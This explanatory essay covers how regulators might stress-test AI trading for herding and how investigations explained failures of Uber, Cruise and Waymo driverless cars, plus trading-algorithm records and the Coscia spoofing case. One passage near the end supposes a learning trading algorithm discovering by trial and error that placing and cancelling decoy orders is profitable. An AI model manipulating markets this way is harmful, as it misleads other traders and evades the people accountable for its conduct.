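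An authority can use a market-wide stress test to look for similar positions before a crash. It gives many firms the same scenario, asks what each would buy or sell, and adds up the answers. Suppose 40 funds each plan to sell £500 million of bonds, and the market can normally absorb £5 billion a day. Each plan looks modest, but the total is £20 billion, four times what the market can normally absorb in a day. The authority can then tell the funds how far prices would fall and ask what they would do next. However, firms have to predict their own behaviour, which is hard if a learning algorithm will make the decisions. The authority could instead connect the firms' algorithms to a shared simulator, where they could send orders without revealing their code, but the algorithms might behave differently with real money.

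The Bank of England warned in its April 2025 *Financial Stability in Focus* analysis that AI-based trading could lead firms to take similar positions and act alike under stress, which would amplify shocks. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee called for stress tests of AI-driven shocks (Gerace, 2026, *BOE, FCA must stress-test AI risks to financial system, lawmakers say*).

In April, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, replied in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026). She agrees that such tests are valuable and describes work with other countries to simulate when AI trading agents would herd. This work may also explore whether the agents' goals could take account of the public interest. The Bank is also analysing AI scenarios so that its broader stress tests, including system-wide ones, cover them. The letter gives no results from this work.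 It reports that financial firms did not yet seem to be using generative or agentic AI in ways that threatened the whole system, but that the risk could grow quickly.

Breeden also discusses suppliers that many firms share. The British Treasury can designate a company as a "critical third party" if its failure would threaten financial stability, which brings it under the regulators' oversight. A provider of AI models could qualify, but at the time of the letter the Treasury had not designated any company. The Treasury Committee wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. Designation would help if a provider's service failed, but it is less clear that it would help if the service worked perfectly and gave every firm the same bad advice.

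IOSCO, the organisation of national securities regulators, published a toolkit for supervising AI on 25 May 2026. Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report Supervisory Toolkit for AI use in Capital Markets* (2026) describes it as non-binding and as covering every type of AI system, from development to retirement. The toolkit is meant to help each regulator oversee the firms it already supervises. That can improve each firm's controls, but it will not by itself reveal how similar the firms' algorithms are. *AI in capital markets*, from the Dutch markets regulator AFM, lists correlated models and shared data sources as weaknesses of the market as a whole. To measure them, regulators would have to ask many firms the same questions, such as which model and data they use and what would make them sell, and compare the answers across borders.

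## What explaining a single event adds to safety

An explanation of a single event can disprove a company's claim that its system is safe but cannot prove it. It also helps engineers find faults and helps courts and regulators decide who is responsible.

### Reconstruction, replay and the inside of the network

Investigators can reconstruct an event from logs, which record what the system detected, predicted and did at each moment. They can replay the event in a simulator with one factor altered, to see whether the outcome changes. Or they can examine the neural network's internal computation, for instance with saliency maps. For a car that hits a pedestrian, these methods answer different questions:

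| Method | Question | Use in the Uber, Cruise and Waymo cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction from logs | What did the system take her for, and when did it brake? | All three |
| Replay with one factor altered | Would the car have missed her with another braking system switched on? | Uber |
| Explanation of the internal computation | Which parts of the image made the network label her a bicycle? | None, judging by the published findings |

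A replay needs more guesswork than a reconstruction. Once the simulated car brakes earlier than the real one did, the recorded camera images no longer match its position. The simulator has to generate new images and predict how the pedestrian and other drivers would have reacted.

### Uber in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's driving system and a human operator behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents for the US government, had Uber play back the sensor data and built a timeline from it. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives these stages:

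| Seconds before impact | The system's label for the woman | Its prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | She will stay where she is |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | She will stay where she is |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | She will move along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | She will move along the next lane, or stay where she is |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | She will stay where she is |
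| 2.5 | Bicycle | She will move along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | She will stay where she is, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | She will be in the car's path |

Each time the system changed the label, it discarded the woman's earlier positions, so it never detected that she was walking steadily across the road. It treated her either as a stationary object or as a vehicle or bicycle that would follow its lane. It never labelled her a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

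When the system finally recognised the danger, it held back emergency braking for one second. Uber had programmed this delay because it was worried about false alarms, and wanted time for the system to check the hazard or for the operator to take over. After that second, the system could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, and it was not designed to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact. It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h).

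The system could brake at up to 7 m/s², and could increase its braking by no more than 5 m/s² each second. At those limits, a car travelling at 44 mph needs about 41 metres to stop, which it would cover in 2.1 seconds without braking. A correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact would therefore have been early enough for the car to stop, but one at 1.2 seconds was too late.

Uber's totals gave little warning of this, and a reader might have concluded from them that other drivers were the main danger. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. In the previous 18 months, they had been in 37 crashes and incidents in self-driving mode, and in 33 of those another vehicle had hit the test car.

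The car's factory-fitted emergency braking was off during the crash, because Uber and Volvo considered it incompatible with Uber's system. Volvo then simulated the crash with the braking on, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. The car missed her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. This is good evidence that switching the braking off removed useful protection. It does not show that the braking had an 85% chance of saving her, since Volvo assumed ideal sensors and the 20 variations were not a random sample.

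Police also tested how far away an attentive operator could have seen her. One officer stood on the road at night in dark clothes, holding a bicycle, while another drove the same car slowly towards the site. The driver could see the first officer from 637 feet (194 metres), nearly ten seconds away at the car's speed in the crash. This is a generous estimate, because the driver knew where to look.

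The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. She had looked down towards her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving, and her account was streaming a television show. The NTSB also listed contributing factors, including Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, the pedestrian's crossing of the road, and weak oversight by Arizona's transport department. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

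Any one of three things would probably have prevented the death: an attentive operator, Volvo's braking, or a system that remembered where the woman had been. A replay can test each separately, but it cannot show how to divide the blame among them. The NTSB does not assign legal fault, and US law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages.

Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when a crash is unavoidable. It also made Volvo's emergency braking available while its own system was driving.

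### Cruise in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, according to Smart Cities Dive. It stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (six metres). She survived with serious injuries.

A table of crashes would list this as one injury crash that another driver started. It would not separately list the dragging, which the robotaxi caused.

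Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Exponent produced a second-by-second account, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* explains that Cruise's system detected and tracked the woman correctly until the first car hit her. Carrier Management (2024) reports that the system then failed to detect where she was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about its own position. It therefore drove on instead of making an emergency stop.

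Pulling over after a minor collision is usually sensible because it gets the car out of traffic. The explanation showed that the system could apply this rule when someone was under the car. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed how they respond after a collision. It estimated in its recall report that, without the change, a collision with a similar risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 to 100 million miles. Cruise had driven only about five million driverless miles, so years could easily have passed before another such collision appeared in its crash totals.

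Cruise's account of the event also became evidence about the company. Electrek (2024) describes a 45-second video that showed the dragging. Cruise said it had tried to send regulators the whole video, but that internet problems let only part of it through. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise said one reason was that it had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. The chief executive resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff (Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024)). In 2024, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

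The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated how Cruise had dealt with regulators. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, notes that the firm's clients include both Cruise and General Motors. The firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but includes nothing about those at General Motors. An accurate, detailed explanation can still leave out people who share responsibility, especially if one of them is paying for the explanation.

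### Waymo and school buses

American drivers have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo robotaxis slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove on before the children had finished crossing or boarding.

Waymo gave the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it had to file with NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator. The cars had long had a feature that made them move out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. It caused no such trouble until a software release on 20 August changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, a waiting robotaxi sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to clear the way. The fault came from combining the old feature with the new predictions, so engineers who tested either one alone could have missed it.

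Based on a single media report, NHTSA opened an inquiry in October 2025 into Waymo's cars illegally passing school buses. Crash figures did not reveal the problem because no collisions had occurred. Counting violations, which are much more common than crashes, helped Waymo's engineers notice that the cars were doing this more often, but they still had to examine individual events to find the cause.

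Waymo updated the 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November so that clearing the way no longer took priority over waiting for the bus. The company knew of 12 related traffic citations.

On 12 January 2026, another Waymo passed a school bus in Austin, for a different reason. According to the NTSB, the car stopped and sent a question to a remote agent in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent wrongly answered "No", and the car drove on. This violation would look the same as the earlier ones in a count, but no change to the car's priorities would have corrected the agent's answer.

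Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, concludes that the recall did not fully solve the problem. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo reported the repair complete (Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026)). Schools had documented 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026)).

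School Bus Fleet reports thousands of illegal school bus passings in Austin during the school year, the vast majority by human drivers. Because there are far more human drivers than robotaxis, these counts do not show which group passes illegally more often per bus encountered.

### Waymo and closed freeway lanes

Waymo's freeway problems followed a similar course, but the regulator responded more strongly. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had added new precautions. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes these events to the system sometimes failing to recognise a construction zone and sometimes giving more weight to avoiding other freeway hazards.

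The company again restricted freeway driving. From 16 June it installed software that recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car if it might be in one. It began returning to freeways on 25 June.

Eight more closed-lane events followed between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated its software again on 6 November, but Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that three cars entered coned-off lanes days later. Another tried to get past police cars holding back traffic and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

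On 11 November, the California DMV changed Waymo's permit to keep its driverless cars off the state's freeways (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The DMV called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering active work zones. Waymo then suspended freeway driving in all five U.S. areas where it had offered the service, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

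Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. The fault involving closed lanes has no repair yet, so the company is keeping its cars off freeways (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The other recall followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. A Waymo had followed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked the officer. Waymo finished repairing that fault on 6 November (Claims Journal, 2026, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*).

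Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events, so its excellent injury record was unaffected. The DMV reasonably did not consider that record sufficient, since a car moving at freeway speed among people on foot could kill several of them, and Waymo had already explained and repaired this kind of failure once. Each new event undermined the claim that the June software had solved the problem.

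### What a data recorder has to store

All these explanations depended on what data the cars had stored and who controlled the data. The Volvo in Tempe had factory-fitted modules that kept 8 to 15 seconds of data, which the NTSB used to check Uber's figures for the car's movements. But only Uber's logs contained the changing labels that explained the crash.

The UN rules of June 2026 require automated vehicles to have a data recorder. GlobalAutoRegs lists a proposal from May 2026 to amend the draft rules so that the recorder stores images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. In Tempe, seven seconds would have covered the whole time from when the radar first detected the woman to the crash.

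Investigators need the system's intermediate results as well as images, because images show what was in front of the car but not that the system had labelled a woman a bicycle. To replay the event, they also need the exact software version and enough sensor data to run it. A recorder that saved data only when there was a collision would have saved nothing about the school buses or closed lanes.

*Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) notes that engineers can trace an error in a modular system to a particular module. Uber's log was readable because its system produced a label and a predicted path for each object. An end-to-end system that goes straight from images to steering might log only that the car kept going.

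### Tracing an order to an algorithm

Trading supervisors usually have better records than crash investigators, because exchanges store every order, including those that caused no harm. In the EU, exchanges must keep these records for at least five years.

Each firm must also give every algorithm a permanent code unique to that program or strategy. When the firm reports a trade, it must identify the person or algorithm that decided to make it and the one that carried it out. Exchanges keep the same identifiers with the orders they receive.

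Suppose a supervisor notices that a share price dips for a few seconds every afternoon. The supervisor can list the orders from those seconds, sort them by algorithm code, and find that most of the selling came from one code. The supervisor can then search for that code on other days and in other shares to see whether the algorithm regularly sells this way, and ask the firm who designed the algorithm, what it was for, and which version was running.

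Without the codes, a firm that runs forty algorithms through one account could mix their orders, and a harmful strategy might be hard to see in the total. But the codes do not give the reason for an order, which the supervisor also has to find for some offences.

### Intent, and the Coscia case

US law on futures trading bans spoofing, which it defines as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Market makers routinely cancel most of their orders, because they update their quotes whenever prices move. Two orders can have the same size, price and lifetime, yet only one may be illegal, because the offence depends on what the trader intended when placing the order. A high cancellation rate may justify an investigation, but it does not prove spoofing.

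Michael Coscia was the first person a US jury convicted under this ban. In 2011 he used two programs to trade futures. A program placed a small order to buy at a low price, then much larger sell orders. These made it look as if many people wanted to sell. The price fell, someone sold to the small order, and the program cancelled the large ones within a fraction of a second. It then did the same in reverse to sell at a higher price. Coscia made about $1.4 million in under three months.

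In the order records, about 36% of Coscia's small orders on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange led to trades, compared with 0.08% of the large ones. Coscia argued in his defence that the large orders were real because anyone could have traded with them while they lasted. But the programmer testified that Coscia had asked for large orders that would act "like a decoy". The programs were also designed to cancel a large order as soon as any part of it traded, which a trader who really wanted the order filled would have no reason to do.

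The jury convicted Coscia in 2015, a judge sentenced him to three years in prison, and an appeal court upheld the conviction in 2017. Each charge concerned particular orders, so prosecutors had to show why the program had sent those orders, not just that Coscia cancelled many orders. They used ordinary evidence, including the order records, the program's rules and the programmer's memory of the instructions.

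EU law depends less on intent. An order that gives a false impression of supply or demand can count as manipulation whatever the trader intended, unless the trader had legitimate reasons and followed an accepted market practice. Criminal penalties for serious cases, however, require intent. The reason for an order therefore matters, either as proof of the offence or as part of the defence.

Learning algorithms could make intent much harder to prove. If an algorithm learned by trial and error that placing and cancelling large orders was profitable, there might be no programmer who had been told to build a decoy. Prosecutors would have to look for someone who had noticed what the algorithm was doing and let it continue. The EU's approach suits such a case better because the supervisor can start from the effect of the orders.

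### Evidence that explanations make systems safer

In all three driving cases, engineers changed the software after explaining a failure. This is evidence that explanations are useful, but weak evidence of how much safer they made the cars, because nobody can compare the fleets with identical ones whose failures went unexplained. Waymo's record is mixed, since violations continued after it explained and repaired both kinds of failure. Atakishiyev and colleagues argue that explanations can contribute to the safety analysis of driving systems, but they found in 2024 that researchers had not rigorously studied how explanations affect safety.

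Experiments with volunteers give some indication of how explanations affect oversight. In 2015, Jeamin Koo and colleagues put 64 people in a driving simulator with automatic braking. Just before the car braked, some heard what it was about to do ("The car is braking"), some heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), and some heard both. Those who heard only what the car was doing drove poorly, those who heard only the reason did better, and those who heard both drove most safely but liked it less. This supports giving explanations to a person who shares the driving, but a robotaxi has no such person.

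In 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues reported experiments in which about 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a model. Participants who could see exactly how the model calculated its prices were worse than the others at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, perhaps because they had too much information to take in. A compliance officer with an explanation for every trading order might have the same difficulty.

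Explanations may also be least useful for faults that nobody suspects. In 2022, Julius Adebayo and colleagues trained image-recognition networks to rely on misleading signals, then tested whether common explanation methods revealed this. The methods could help only if the researchers already knew which signal to look for.

These results suggest that investigating particular failures is more useful than constantly giving people reasons for a system's decisions. None of them measures harm on real roads or in real markets.

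### Repairing one failure at a time

A company can explain and repair every failure it sees and still have a dangerous system because of the failures it has not seen. Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo filed at least five recalls. Four concerned school buses, construction zones, closed lanes and manual traffic control. Another concerned flooded roads, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that might slow but not stop there. No explanation of the school-bus violations would have led an engineer to the problem with flooded roads.

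Ordinary software has the same problem. In 1984 Edward Adams studied failures in IBM's software and found that about a third of the faults were so rare that each would cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Repairing one such fault makes almost no difference to a single computer. But a fleet of 4,000 cars that each run 15 hours a day accumulates 5,000 years of use in about two years, so it would eventually encounter many of them.

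Explanations can help to estimate how much danger remains. Suppose engineers trace every failure over *T* miles to its cause, and *f*₁ of the causes have each produced exactly one failure. A method that I. J. Good published in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's, then gives an estimate of how often causes that have not yet appeared will produce failures:

rate of failures from unseen causes ≈ *f*₁ / *T*

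If many causes of failure have appeared only once, there are probably many others that have not appeared yet. Suppose a fleet has 50 failures in 100 million miles, and engineers trace them to 20 causes, 12 of which appeared once. Even if they repair all 20 perfectly, they should expect about 12 failures from new causes in the next 100 million miles. If the 50 failures had instead come from five causes that each appeared ten times, the estimate would be close to zero. The total is the same in both cases, so engineers can tell them apart only by explaining each failure.

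The estimate assumes that conditions stay the same and that repairs cause no new faults. Waymo's school-bus problem began with a software release, so the second assumption is doubtful. The estimate also does not account for severity, though 12 cars stopping unnecessarily is much less serious than 12 entering a construction zone.

Engineers can make a repair cover more than the failure that prompted it. Uber changed its system to keep the history of every object whose label changes, which helped with people pushing prams or shopping trolleys as well as a woman with a bicycle. To check such a repair, engineers could simulate hundreds of variations on the original event, with different objects, speeds and lighting, and look for any in which the car still fails to stop. Waymo's June software was also meant to deal with construction zones in general, but its cars were entering closed lanes again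 by October.
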